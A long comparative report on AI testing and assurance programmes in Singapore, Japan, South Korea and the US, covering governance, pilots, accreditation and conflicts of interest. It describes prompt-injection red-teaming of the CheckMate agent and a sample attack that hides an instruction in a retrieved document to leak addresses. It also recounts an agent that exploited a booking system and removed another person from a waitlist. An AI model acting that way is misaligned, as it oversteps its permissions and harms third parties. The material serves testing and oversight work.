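Singapore built testing software first and wrote detailed guidance on testing later. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, developed a tool called AI Verify in consultation with companies such as Google, Microsoft and the bank DBS. It released the tool for an international pilot in May 2022, and more than 50 companies showed interest. Testing technology was still immature, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. The agency founded the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 so that experts from around the world could help improve the technology. The foundation and IMDA have since moved on to guidelines and then to a proposed international standard.

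### Who decides what the foundation builds

IMDA wholly owns the foundation, a nonprofit company with more than 200 members. Organisations join as premier or general members. Each premier member appoints one representative to the governing committee, and these representatives elect its chair. The chair may also appoint non-voting committee members. The premier members include AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Resaro sells AI testing, and the others sell computing, software or AI services.

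Under the AI Verify Foundation's charter, the committee advises on strategy and sets the direction of the foundation's product development plan. It aims for consensus, but if it has to vote, two-thirds of the premier members' representatives must be present, and a majority decides. If the eight named companies were the only premier members, six would make a quorum and four votes would be enough. The committee meets in confidence unless it chooses otherwise.

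A footnote to the charter limits this power. Premier and general members are contractual partners with none of the legal rights of a company's members, so IMDA presumably makes the final decision if it disagrees with the committee. The charter does not state what premier members pay and leaves each member's duties to a separate agreement. It requires contributors to license their code under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Members own whatever they create with the foundation's code, so a testing firm can build a commercial product on it.

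### From a prompt to a test report

The foundation offers two main tools. The AI Verify toolkit tests "traditional" AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, for fairness, explainability (whether people can find out why the model gave an answer) and robustness (whether the model copes with unusual or altered inputs). Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, tests large language models (LLMs) and applications built on them. It runs benchmarks, which score a system's replies to a fixed set of prompts, and supports red-teaming.

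IMDA describes a test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages for WhatsApp users. Its LLM agent reads screenshots, scans links and browses web pages, then writes a note for the user. CheckMate's team worried that attackers might get the agent to label a fraudulent message as genuine, so the British company Advai tried to trick it.

Advai began with public benchmarks, including 300 samples from one set of attacks and 100 prompts from another that hides instructions in material an application reads. These gave a quick first picture but did not target WhatsApp scams. Advai therefore added 386 human-written prompts that used role-play, doctored content and subtle changes of the kind scammers make, and had a language model generate more. Software then searched CheckMate's replies for signs of a successful attack, another language model judged them, and human experts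 reviewed the results. Advai found the custom prompts essential for uncovering weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

The application's owner then decides whether the result is good enough. IMDA advises organisations to set a pass mark before the test and to read the failures afterwards, because an application that is right 99% of the time may be dangerously wrong in the remaining 1%. For CheckMate, telling a user that one convincing scam is genuine could be worse than giving a dozen clumsy replies. An organisation may change its pass mark after the test, but only with evidence and a written record.

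### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Advai's work was part of a pilot that IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. They wanted to learn how companies test finished applications, since most research had focused on the underlying models. By May they had brought together 17 organisations that deploy AI and 16 specialist testers. About half of the 33 came from Singapore, and the rest from eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Taiwan. Some deployers and testers paired up on their own, and the foundation matched the others.

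To qualify for the pilot, an application had to use at least one LLM or similar model and be in use or about to be. An outside organisation had to test the application itself, not just its model or the company's paperwork. The deployer chose which risks mattered. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists inaccuracy as a concern in 15 cases, breaches of application-specific rules and unsafe content in nine each, unfair bias and reputational damage in five each, and security and data disclosure in three each. The table gives examples of how testers measured these risks.

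| Application | Risk | What the tester measured |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | How outcomes for different groups compared, by sex, race and both together |
| Changi Airport's chatbot for visitors | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | How often drafts contained inventions or contradictions, and how similar drafts from the same inputs were |
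| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigators | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates, amounts and key instructions were present and correct |

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital, for example, had old patient records, but someone had to annotate them before software could use them to check answers. Five cases faced limits on access to the application's interface or on its speed, and five faced confidentiality, privacy or security rules. In four, testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application, and in four they struggled to get time with subject experts. Three had trouble because the same input produced different answers.

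The tests were also small. Many pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. With 300 independent prompts, a tester has about a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one reply in 100, but only about a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs in one reply in 1,000.

Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI gave in the report. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. The correction strengthens his argument that testers cannot find rare failures by trying prompts at random. His company instead invented types of airport visitor and used an LLM to write large numbers of unusual questions for them.

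### What the pilot's organisers concluded

The foundation's four main lessons were that testers should focus on the risks that matter for the application, expect to create their own test data, examine the application's internal steps as well as its output, and use large language models (LLMs) as judges only with care. At least 13 of the 17 cases used human reviewers, and at least 13 used LLM judges. An LLM can score thousands of replies cheaply, but people have to check a sample of its scores because a badly instructed judge can be wrong without anyone noticing.

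The hospital's test shows why an application's intermediate steps matter. The application reads medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient under standard guidelines. The testing firm Softserve compared the final output with answers a medical expert had approved, and added two checks that did not need an LLM judge. One compared the facts the application had extracted with the correct facts. The other ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, an engineer knows to look at how the application used the guideline.

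The problem in the chatbot example, where two teams used one word for different things, also occurred in the pilot. Testers often measure an answer's "faithfulness" to its source, which can mean either that the source supports the answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a patient's records don't mention allergies but a summary lists one, the summary fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Participants asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result, and for tester accreditation, more training and more automation.

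The pilot relied less on shared software than the foundation's history might suggest. Ten testers used their own proprietary platforms, and the rest used custom scripts and existing testing libraries. The foundation planned to use the findings to improve Moonshot, so in this case lessons passed mainly from private tools to the public one.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier for banks and hospitals to take part, and the organisers could still study how the pairs worked. But the pilot offers little evidence of how often the applications failed, or whether anyone fixed them.

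### Starter kits and a sandbox

IMDA published a draft "starter kit" of voluntary testing guidelines alongside the pilot's findings in May 2025. The draft covered four risks: made-up or false answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and attacks through prompts. More than 60 companies commented on it. In January 2026, IMDA released version 1.0, which added bias in decision-making. Under the guidelines, organisations should identify their risks and set pass marks, run the tests, and then analyse the results. They should test the application's output first and examine its parts if the output is disappointing.

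IMDA recommends using a common benchmark where one suits the purpose. Moonshot already had one for content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries. In January, IMDA was developing others on Singapore's general facts, its law and content that is unacceptable there, and expected to add them to Moonshot by 2026. There is no standard benchmark for data leaks because leaks depend on which data an application can access. The company in the chatbot example would have to write its own questions and decide whether an office telephone number counts as private.

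A company would also choose its own pass mark. IMDA rejected a universal one because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer questions. That is sensible, but it means customers can't compare two chatbots by whether their companies report passing. IMDA acknowledges this and wants test results to become comparable enough to rank applications publicly.

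The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The OECD policy database's entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), still listed it as ongoing in May 2026. By then the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total apparently includes the pilot's 17 cases, since the latest group had 13. The new cases included a chatbot that gives children early emotional support, another that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses, and an accounting application that uses AI agents.

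Agents needed their own guidance because the first kit concentrated on applications that generate text. On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second kit, which treats continuous monitoring and retesting as a separate fourth step rather than as part of analysing the results. The kit drew on the sandbox and on Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for safety risks. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA also consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent told to book a gym class that found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Testers who follow the new kit therefore check the final booking, which tools the agent used, what information it read and whether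 it kept within its permissions.

### A proposal for an international standard

Singapore's proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers methods for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposal was on the agenda when the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI met in Singapore in April 2026, a meeting that more than 35 national bodies were due to attend. IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the government agency that supports Singaporean companies and promotes standards, write in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that the text builds on the AI Verify toolkit, the first starter kit and the sandbox.

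The two agencies called it the first international standard of its kind, but in April it was only a proposal. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that ISO standards typically take several years of review and balloting. The starter kits will therefore remain the working guidance for some time.

NIST's zero drafts also give a committee an early text, but Singapore can add that testers have already tried similar methods on real applications. The pilot is good evidence that companies can run such tests in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that the tests find most serious faults, since the main report gives no figure for how many they missed. Before agreeing on a method, committee members could ask for trials with planted faults, like the fictitious customer records in the chatbot example.

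### Accreditation for firms and training for people

The foundation's most organised work on competence is its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced in May 2026. The programme accredits firms, whereas the British consortium is writing a skills framework for individuals. Applicants must show that they can carry out the tests they sell, and their ability is judged against guidelines such as the starter kit. They also need a track record, sound finances, enough capacity and a commitment to do business in Singapore. The foundation charges no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months.

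In October the foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were also testers in the 2025 pilot. This is natural in a young market, since those firms had recent work to show, but it is unclear whether newcomers will qualify as easily. Ng said accreditation covers specific testing skills and does not mean a firm can test every kind of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation also does not certify that any system is safe.

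The criteria listed in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover competence, reputation, finances and capacity, but none is specifically about independence from clients. A firm could therefore meet all of them and still depend on one large customer for most of its income. Yet one tester, Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, said accreditation would let firms prove their independence as well as their competence.

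Training for individuals is more scattered. During the April standards meeting, IMDA and EnterpriseSG hosted a basic workshop with the American National Standards Institute for Southeast Asian countries, and another for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Both taught participants about standards, not how to run a test. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* says companies could also improve their own testing skills by learning from experts. This is useful, but it is a by-product of paid testing, and the foundation does not appear to offer a competency framework or certificate for individual testers. The assessors in the chatbot example would have to learn from their employer, even if it was accredited.

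### Members with something to sell

IMDA relies on companies because they own the applications and have much of the expertise in testing them. The agency also wants to create a market for independent testing and help organisations adopt AI with more confidence. A voluntary programme with confidential results lets IMDA learn from real products before it knows enough to write sensible requirements.

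The same companies have a commercial interest in what those requirements become. Resaro has a vote on the foundation's governing committee. It tested applications in the pilot, during which its Miguel Fernandes was among those asking for accreditation. IMDA thanked Resaro for contributing to the starter kit, and the foundation then accredited the company under a programme that uses the kit to judge competence. Resaro also promotes its own five-level quality scale for AI products, and Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes case studies of the method, including work connected with the pilot. None of this shows that Resaro received special treatment, and the charter gives the governing committee no role in accreditation decisions. But a rival could reasonably ask who made the decision and whether anyone with a conflict of interest stepped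 aside, and the programme's page doesn't address either question.

Membership can also help sell a product. Zypero Intellect (2026), which sells risk ratings for AI agents, announced in July that it had joined the foundation and described its product in the same press release. NIST restricts what members of its consortium may say, partly so that customers don't mistake membership for approval. Buyers in Singapore could make the same mistake, because general members can be AI vendors as well as users, and membership is separate from accreditation.

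Voluntary participation also affects the evidence behind the guidelines. A company that suspects its chatbot is unsafe has good reason not to take part, and participants choose which risks to test. Twelve of the pilot's 17 applications were for staff rather than the public, and 12 had a person checking or otherwise involved in the work. The resulting methods may suit cautious companies better than a start-up that sells an unsupervised agent to consumers. IMDA's acknowledgements in the first starter kit list companies, individuals, government bodies and research institutions, but have no heading for civil society groups, which might have pressed for tests that no deployer asked for.

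Criticism from people without a stake in the programme is hard to find, and the bluntest remarks come from the testers. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Vulcan co-founder Alex Leung complained that many testers simply run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He argued that proper tests have to fit the application, its tools and its data. The CheckMate test supports his argument, but Vulcan sells customised testing and gained its accreditation five months later.

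## Japan and South Korea: industry groups attached to a safety institute

In Japan and South Korea, a national AI safety institute and the ministries behind it decide what to produce, whereas Singapore's foundation gives companies seats on the committee that plans its products. Both countries opened their institutes in 2024 and attached groups in which companies work with researchers on guidance and tests. South Korea has since put legal duties on AI companies, and Japanese officials proposed some in November 2026, so companies in both countries could be judged by guidance they helped write.

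### One agency for tests and examinations

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 with its secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). IPA also runs the national examinations for IT engineers and publishes digital skills standards, so in principle it could add a new testing method to a syllabus and then to an exam itself.

AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) lists six teams at the institute, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and practical use. None is responsible for exams or skills standards, and the report describes no qualification for people who test AI.

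The institute makes teaching material, including introductory videos, and has written one document that resembles a competency framework, a guide to the job of chief AI officer and the skills it needs. In an interview for マイナビニュース's *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), the institute's deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, cited a survey in which about 40% of Japanese companies had a chief AI officer. The institute wrote the guide because nobody had clearly defined the job or its skills. The guide is much more useful to executives who decide whether to use a chatbot than to the assessors who read the chatbot's replies.

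The institute may be too small to do more. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, a third of them on loan from other jobs, and it answers to the Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies. AISI Japan wrote that its partners' different rules for handling information make it hard to act quickly, and that public-sector pay makes it hard to hire. In December 2025 the prime minister set a target of 200 staff, to match Britain. Three months later the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, presented slides on its plans, which focus on building benchmarks and on the state's own ability to test (村上, 2026, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*).

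### Writing guides with the companies that sell AI

Most of the joint work with industry takes place in a working group that the institute set up in March 2025. More than 30 organisations take part, ministries observe, and Mitsubishi Research Institute, a research company, handles the administration. The group began with four subgroups, described in the slides that open with 西村, *主催者挨拶*.

| Subgroup | Leader | Planned output for the year to March 2026 |
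|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Ubie, a health technology company | A guide and check sheets for health software that is not a medical device |
| Robotics | AIST, a national research institute | A guide for developers and providers, with a café delivery robot and a remote-controlled robot as examples |
| Data quality | IPA | An updated guidebook and a checklist |
| Conformity assessment | The safety institute | A report on how to check that AI meets set requirements |

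The healthcare and robotics subgroups follow the same procedure. Members choose a use of AI, list its risks, write test scenarios and prepare data. They then run the test with the institute's software or in a mock environment, and write a guide based on what they learned. Companies supply most of the experts, so they do much of the testing and drafting.

Ubie's involvement is useful because a health technology company knows how such products fail, which officials would take years to learn. It is also awkward, because if hospitals start asking suppliers to follow the guide, Ubie's competitors will have to meet requirements that Ubie helped choose. The guide covers software outside the rules for medical devices, where hospitals have few other documents to consult.

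The conformity subgroup is working on how to certify AI products, which companies may update every few weeks. Ordinary product certificates suit products like kettles, which stay the same after certification, but handle frequent updates badly. The institute wants to combine a test of the product with an audit of how the company controls its updates, so that buyers have some reason to trust versions released after the test.

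In October 2026 the institute added education and "geo-AI", which works with location data, to the group's fields. It also runs a smaller task force of about ten companies, which has advised it since October 2025 on improving its free testing software.

### From a risk to a red-team report

The subgroups base their work on two guides. One of them, AISI Japan's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), sets out what companies should look for under ten perspectives: harmful output, false or manipulative output, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. Both guides deal mainly with applications built on large language models and with their direct effects on users.

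AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides red-teaming into three processes, and an annex gives practical advice on each. The institute published the guide in September 2024 and added a worked example six months later. For the example, its staff attacked a prototype that looks up documents and uses them to write its answers, then published the risk scenarios, attack scenarios, results report and final report as samples.

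For the invented chatbot, a risk scenario might be that a stranger learns a customer's unpublished address. The attack scenario would then describe one way this could happen, such as an attacker planting a document in the files the chatbot searches, with a hidden instruction to spell out addresses in words. The team carries out the attack and records every reply. Its first report describes what happened, and the final report lists what the chatbot's owner should repair. Starting from the risk makes a team less likely to spend time on attacks that would harm nobody.

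Sample reports also help train new testers, who can compare their own reports with a finished one. But 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, pointed out that the example assumes an exchange of text, so testers need other methods for attacks hidden in pictures or sound. South Korea's institute presented its work on such attacks when 30 people from the two institutes met in October 2026, but the public account of the meeting gives no details.

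Industry influenced the guide before any working group existed. AISI Japan lists red-teaming practice at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among its sources, along with Singapore's Project Moonshot and NIST's draft on misuse risk. Drawing on the three companies was sensible because they had the most experience, but it also means that much of the guide will be familiar to large American developers and new to small Japanese firms.

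Even with both guides, a company had to write its own questions and scoring rules, which takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. The institute therefore released its testing software and sample data in September 2025 for anyone to use and adapt.

### A benchmark that developers build together

Companies following the guides each choose their own tests, so the safety institute is also helping to build common ones. The project, JAI-Trust, began in autumn 2025 with a meeting of about 60 people, mostly on the initiative of AI developers and researchers. The National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year, and the project then moved under the safety institute. Its eight subcommittees cover bias, harmful conversations, false information, risks in particular fields, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), data leaks, agents and security.

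Satoshi Sekine presented the project in May 2026. According to his slides, 関根 (2026), *JAI-Trust*, the tests are built jointly because it is difficult or insincere for an organisation to judge its own model, and criteria written by a single organisation are not enough. A shared test partly solves this because no developer can choose the questions that suit its own product. However, when developers write the questions, test leakage is almost certain unless somebody else writes a second, private set. The institute could do that, and would need to if officials ever relied on the scores.

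About 500 people attended the May event, where the subcommittees explained their designs. Neither Sekine's introduction nor the institute's annual report gives scores from the new benchmark. The institute has published results from its own test of how well models write code for cyberattacks, and it judged the ability of openly available models "limited". On a 16-point scale, GLM-5.2, one of these models, averaged 2.80, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, averaged 5.22.

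### South Korea's consortium

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research organisations signed a memorandum of understanding creating the AI safety consortium. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that they would collaborate on safety frameworks, policy research (including responses to international rules) and technology. The institute also aimed to train people in AI safety, but this was not one of the joint tasks.

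The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said each member had presented what it could contribute. In The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, he promised to share solutions to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles, and insisted that the institute was not a regulator. The institute then had eight staff from ETRI and eventually expected to have about 30. In January 2025, Kim announced a plan to develop a risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others.

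The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* page describes small projects in which a few members work closely together. In a diagram marked as a proposal, the consortium gives the government information and advice, and the government gives the consortium policy direction. The page lists no subgroups, specific projects or findings. The agreement's three subjects (policy, evaluation, and research and development) match the institute's three sections, so members may work with whichever section suits them.

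The clearest product with consortium members' input is the Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risks, which the institute published in March 2026 with examples of Korean law and technology from members. It is useful to Korean readers but a modest achievement, since its main content comes from the original report. ETRI's standards work is more substantial. In November 2025 it announced that it had led the writing of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international overview of how to test AI systems. However, the announcement presents this as ETRI's achievement, so it is weak evidence of what the consortium can do.

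Outsiders can learn a fair amount about how Japan's groups work but little about what their tests found. South Korea's institute has published little about how its consortium works or what its tests found.

### When some of the duties become law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the consortium began, and the act took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, it sets duties of transparency, safety and accountability for high-risk and generative AI. It also provides for the safety institute.

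Voluntary guidance on the same subjects becomes harder to ignore, though it does not automatically become binding. A company that must show it has dealt with a risk will want an accepted method of showing it, and the official judging the company needs one too. If the institute and the country's main developers have already agreed on a method, the company and the official both have good reason to use it. A company can still choose another method, but it will probably have to explain why.

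Details that seemed minor can then matter a great deal. In the chatbot example, the definition of a leak determines whether the 12 replies with published office numbers count. While that definition appears only in a voluntary guide, the replies affect little more than the company's reputation. But if the state then requires companies to limit such leaks and officials adopt the guide's definition, that definition, which the company under investigation may have helped write, will determine whether the replies are violations.

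Member companies can help officials avoid requirements that no laboratory can measure, but they will agree most readily on tests their products already pass. A published record of who proposed each requirement would let outsiders look for this bias, and officials could give less weight to definitions that only the companies wanted.

The Korea AI Safety Institute also advises both companies and the government. Its *AI Safety Policy* lists an AI safety consulting service alongside work with the National AI Committee, which helps set government policy. Before a company tells a consultant about an unsolved fault, it will want to know whether officials who enforce the act could find out. A clear rule on this would protect the company and would probably encourage companies to be more candid with the institute.

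Japan's AI Act, in force since September 2025, is much less strict. It calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the state investigate, guide and advise them, but it contains no penalties. The safety institute plans to provide technical help with these investigations, for example on deepfakes and copyright. The same small staff could therefore write a guide with a company and later help officials investigate its product. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) describes the institute as a neutral "public third party". This description will be more credible if different people do the two jobs.

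### What companies asked for

Japan came close to imposing legal duties in early 2024, when members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law under which the state would supervise developers of the most powerful models and punish those that broke the rules. Industry and standards bodies would have written the detailed requirements. The software trade association BSA (2024) supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave the private sector. When the government consulted on AI legislation the following winter, 38 organisations sent 340 comments, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). The act that followed had no penalties, though this doesn't show that industry's comments were the reason.

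Japanese officials were again considering penalties on 11 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Their proposal would require developers above a certain level of capability to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the state. The government could recommend changes and, if necessary, order them, with penalties for refusal. Existing laws and voluntary guidelines would continue to cover everything else, probably including ordinary customer-service chatbots.

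The officials were advising a panel of seven that includes the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. At the panel's first meeting, two weeks earlier, members had warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law. They also said that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them, and that Japanese firms would carry most of the burden if the state could not enforce it abroad. Other members thought it was time to make some disclosure compulsory. The minutes do not name the speakers, so outsiders cannot tell which of these views came from industry. The proposal's narrow scope addresses the first warning. The other two remain open because the officials had not yet settled the threshold or how to enforce the law against foreign companies.

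Six companies gave evidence on the day of the proposal: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Google, and the Japanese offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The government had not published their presentations by the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI also have cooperation agreements with the safety institute, and the panel's discussion covered the institute's role under the new law.

The panel's choice of threshold could give the institute's tests much more weight. The European Union and California identify powerful models partly by the amount of computing used to train them. A panel member argued that this amount will fall as methods improve, and that Japan should also measure what a model can do. The state would then need a capability test to decide which developers the law covers. Murakami had already proposed that the government base its evaluations on benchmarks built with industry. If Japan adopts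 both ideas, the developers who help write those benchmarks will also help decide whether the law applies to them.

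## The Coalition for Health AI in the United States

Hospitals, universities and companies founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in 2021 to write guidelines for the responsible use of AI in American healthcare. Federal officials took part but did not convene it. CHAI later planned a national network of laboratories to test health AI products. The plan led to a public dispute with members of Congress and later with the leaders of the health department.

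CHAI became a nonprofit in March 2024 and chose Brian Anderson, a physician from the research organisation MITRE, as its chief executive. HIT Consultant (2024) lists John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, as chair of its first board, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, among the members. Two federal officials sat on the board as non-voting observers: Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the digital health centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator of medical devices. The funding was private. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million.

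In *Federal AI Policy*, Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, called CHAI an "industry-led, public-private partnership". It is industry-led, but calling it a public-private partnership is generous, since both officials had left the board by then.

### The plan for assurance laboratories

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed the network in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that several groups were writing standards for evaluating health AI, but that there was no nationwide means of applying them. Tripathi and Tazbaz, both federal officials, were among the nine authors and later joined the board of the group that would carry out the proposal.

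CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* described three levels of evaluation. At the first, a laboratory measures a model's accuracy and bias for one specific use. The second checks how results differ between groups of patients. The third and most demanding tests whether staff can use the model well, and simulates what would happen if a hospital acted on the model's output with its existing staff. For example, a model that raises 50 alarms an hour is of little help, even if it is accurate, on a ward whose nurses can answer only ten. The coalition also planned to monitor models after hospitals began using them, because performance can decline.

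CHAI wanted about 30 laboratories, each with records of past patients from its own part of the country. The choice of patients matters because a model can perform differently in different groups. In an invented example, a laboratory tests a model on 1,000 people with heart failure, and it detects 900 of them (90%), including 855 of 900 in group A (95%) but only 45 of 100 in group B (45%). If half of a hospital's heart failure patients belong to group B, the hospital should expect the model to detect about 70% of all its heart failure patients. The figure for group B is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%, so this hospital would learn more from a laboratory with many more group B patients.

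CHAI had not settled who would pay for tests. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes an October 2024 meeting of about 80 people from member organisations. They agreed that a developer should pay for a test it wanted before FDA review, but disagreed about who should pay for tests for a hospital choosing a product. A developer that pays may expect to pass, as may clients of British assurance firms. If hospitals pay, rich ones can afford better tests than poor ones. A doctor suggested splitting the cost, with the developer's share rising over time.

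CHAI promised to publish results in a national registry, though members at the meeting did not know whether it would be free to read. It also promised that the laboratories would be independent. Anderson told Axios (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024) that they should have no "commercial entanglements with the vendor that they're validating the model for". CHAI planned to certify the laboratories against ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, partly to exclude commercial conflicts of interest.

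Anderson's rule, as he put it, would stop a hospital from testing a supplier it had invested in, but not a start-up whose product competes with the hospital's own. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* describes laboratories expected at Duke, Mayo and Stanford. A source told Fierce Healthcare that these institutions were among the most prolific developers of health algorithms. At the October meeting, a CHAI staff member pointed to manufacturing, where a laboratory may test its own products if it discloses its interests in great detail. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard than a ban, because a start-up that knows its examiner is a rival still has to accept the result.

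### A label that the developer fills in

CHAI's main standards product is the model card, a template it compares to the nutrition label on food. Developers use it to describe a model's training data, methods, intended uses and known limitations. The card resembles the documentation cards a NIST task group is working on, but it is specific to healthcare. In *The organization rolling out AI 'nutrition labels' for healthcare* (Becker's Hospital Review), Anderson said the card should protect vendors' intellectual property while giving hospitals enough information to judge whether a model is safe, effective and free from unjustified bias.

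Under CHAI's original plan, as the Health Podcast Network summarised it, developers would write the cards, laboratories would write separate evaluation reports, and hospitals could compare the two. Without the laboratory's report, a hospital can still use the card to see what the developer claims, for example that a model's training data included no children. But it has to trust the developer's accuracy figures or check them itself, which small hospitals often can't afford.

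### Objections from Congress

Start-ups objected to the plan early, as Reader (2024) reported in March 2024. Anderson replied that small firms should join if they wanted a say in the standards, and that CHAI would be a failure if only universities and large technology companies led it. Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale. Anderson also argued that tests on old records would cost less than clinical trials at several hospitals, and that small rural health systems could become laboratories too.

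Republicans in Congress then took up the issue. At a House hearing on 22 May 2024, for which Cavazzoni, Marks and Shuren wrote the FDA's testimony, *Check Up* (2024), Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the agency would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that Mayo, which had more than 200 AI deployments, employed some of CHAI's leaders. "It does not pass the smell test," she said (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA that they supported the agency's objectives but that CHAI did not ensure small businesses a place in its governance.

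Tripathi and Tazbaz left the board soon afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal officials withdrawal from health AI coalition* dates Anderson's announcement to 4 July. Tripathi said he resigned because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had appointed him its chief AI officer. The FDA said it no longer needed to take part "at that level", although two weeks earlier it had told Fierce Healthcare that it regularly worked with industry groups. Neither Tripathi nor the FDA mentioned Congress in their explanations, but the lawmakers' letter, sent only weeks earlier, probably made the seats harder to defend.

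The department remained interested in laboratories after the two officials left the board. In September 2024 its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network. Anderson said he did not know what she meant. Late that year Miller-Meeks and three other House Republicans asked Tripathi to withdraw support for CHAI's model. They objected to "fee-based assurance labs which would be comprised of companies that compete" and warned of regulatory capture. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, HHS published a plan that cited the JAMA paper. The department wrote that it might consider making rules to encourage public-private testing. The lawmakers therefore had some reason to fear that a voluntary test would become compulsory in practice.

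### From laboratories to partners

CHAI certified its first testing service, BeeKeeperAI's, in late May 2025. BeeKeeperAI's software runs a developer's model on hospital records in a secure environment, so neither the developer nor the hospital has to share confidential information with the other. Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and the Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied the records. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes the service's terms, which differed from the original plan in several ways.

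| | Planned laboratories | BeeKeeperAI's service at launch |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | Accuracy, bias, usability and performance after deployment | Performance of models for chronic heart failure |
| Data | Records from each laboratory's region | Records that two medical schools selected |
| Who pays | Unsettled | The developer |
| Publication | Results in a public registry | The developer decides whether and when |
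| Conflicts of interest | No commercial ties to the vendor | Disclosures and agreements |

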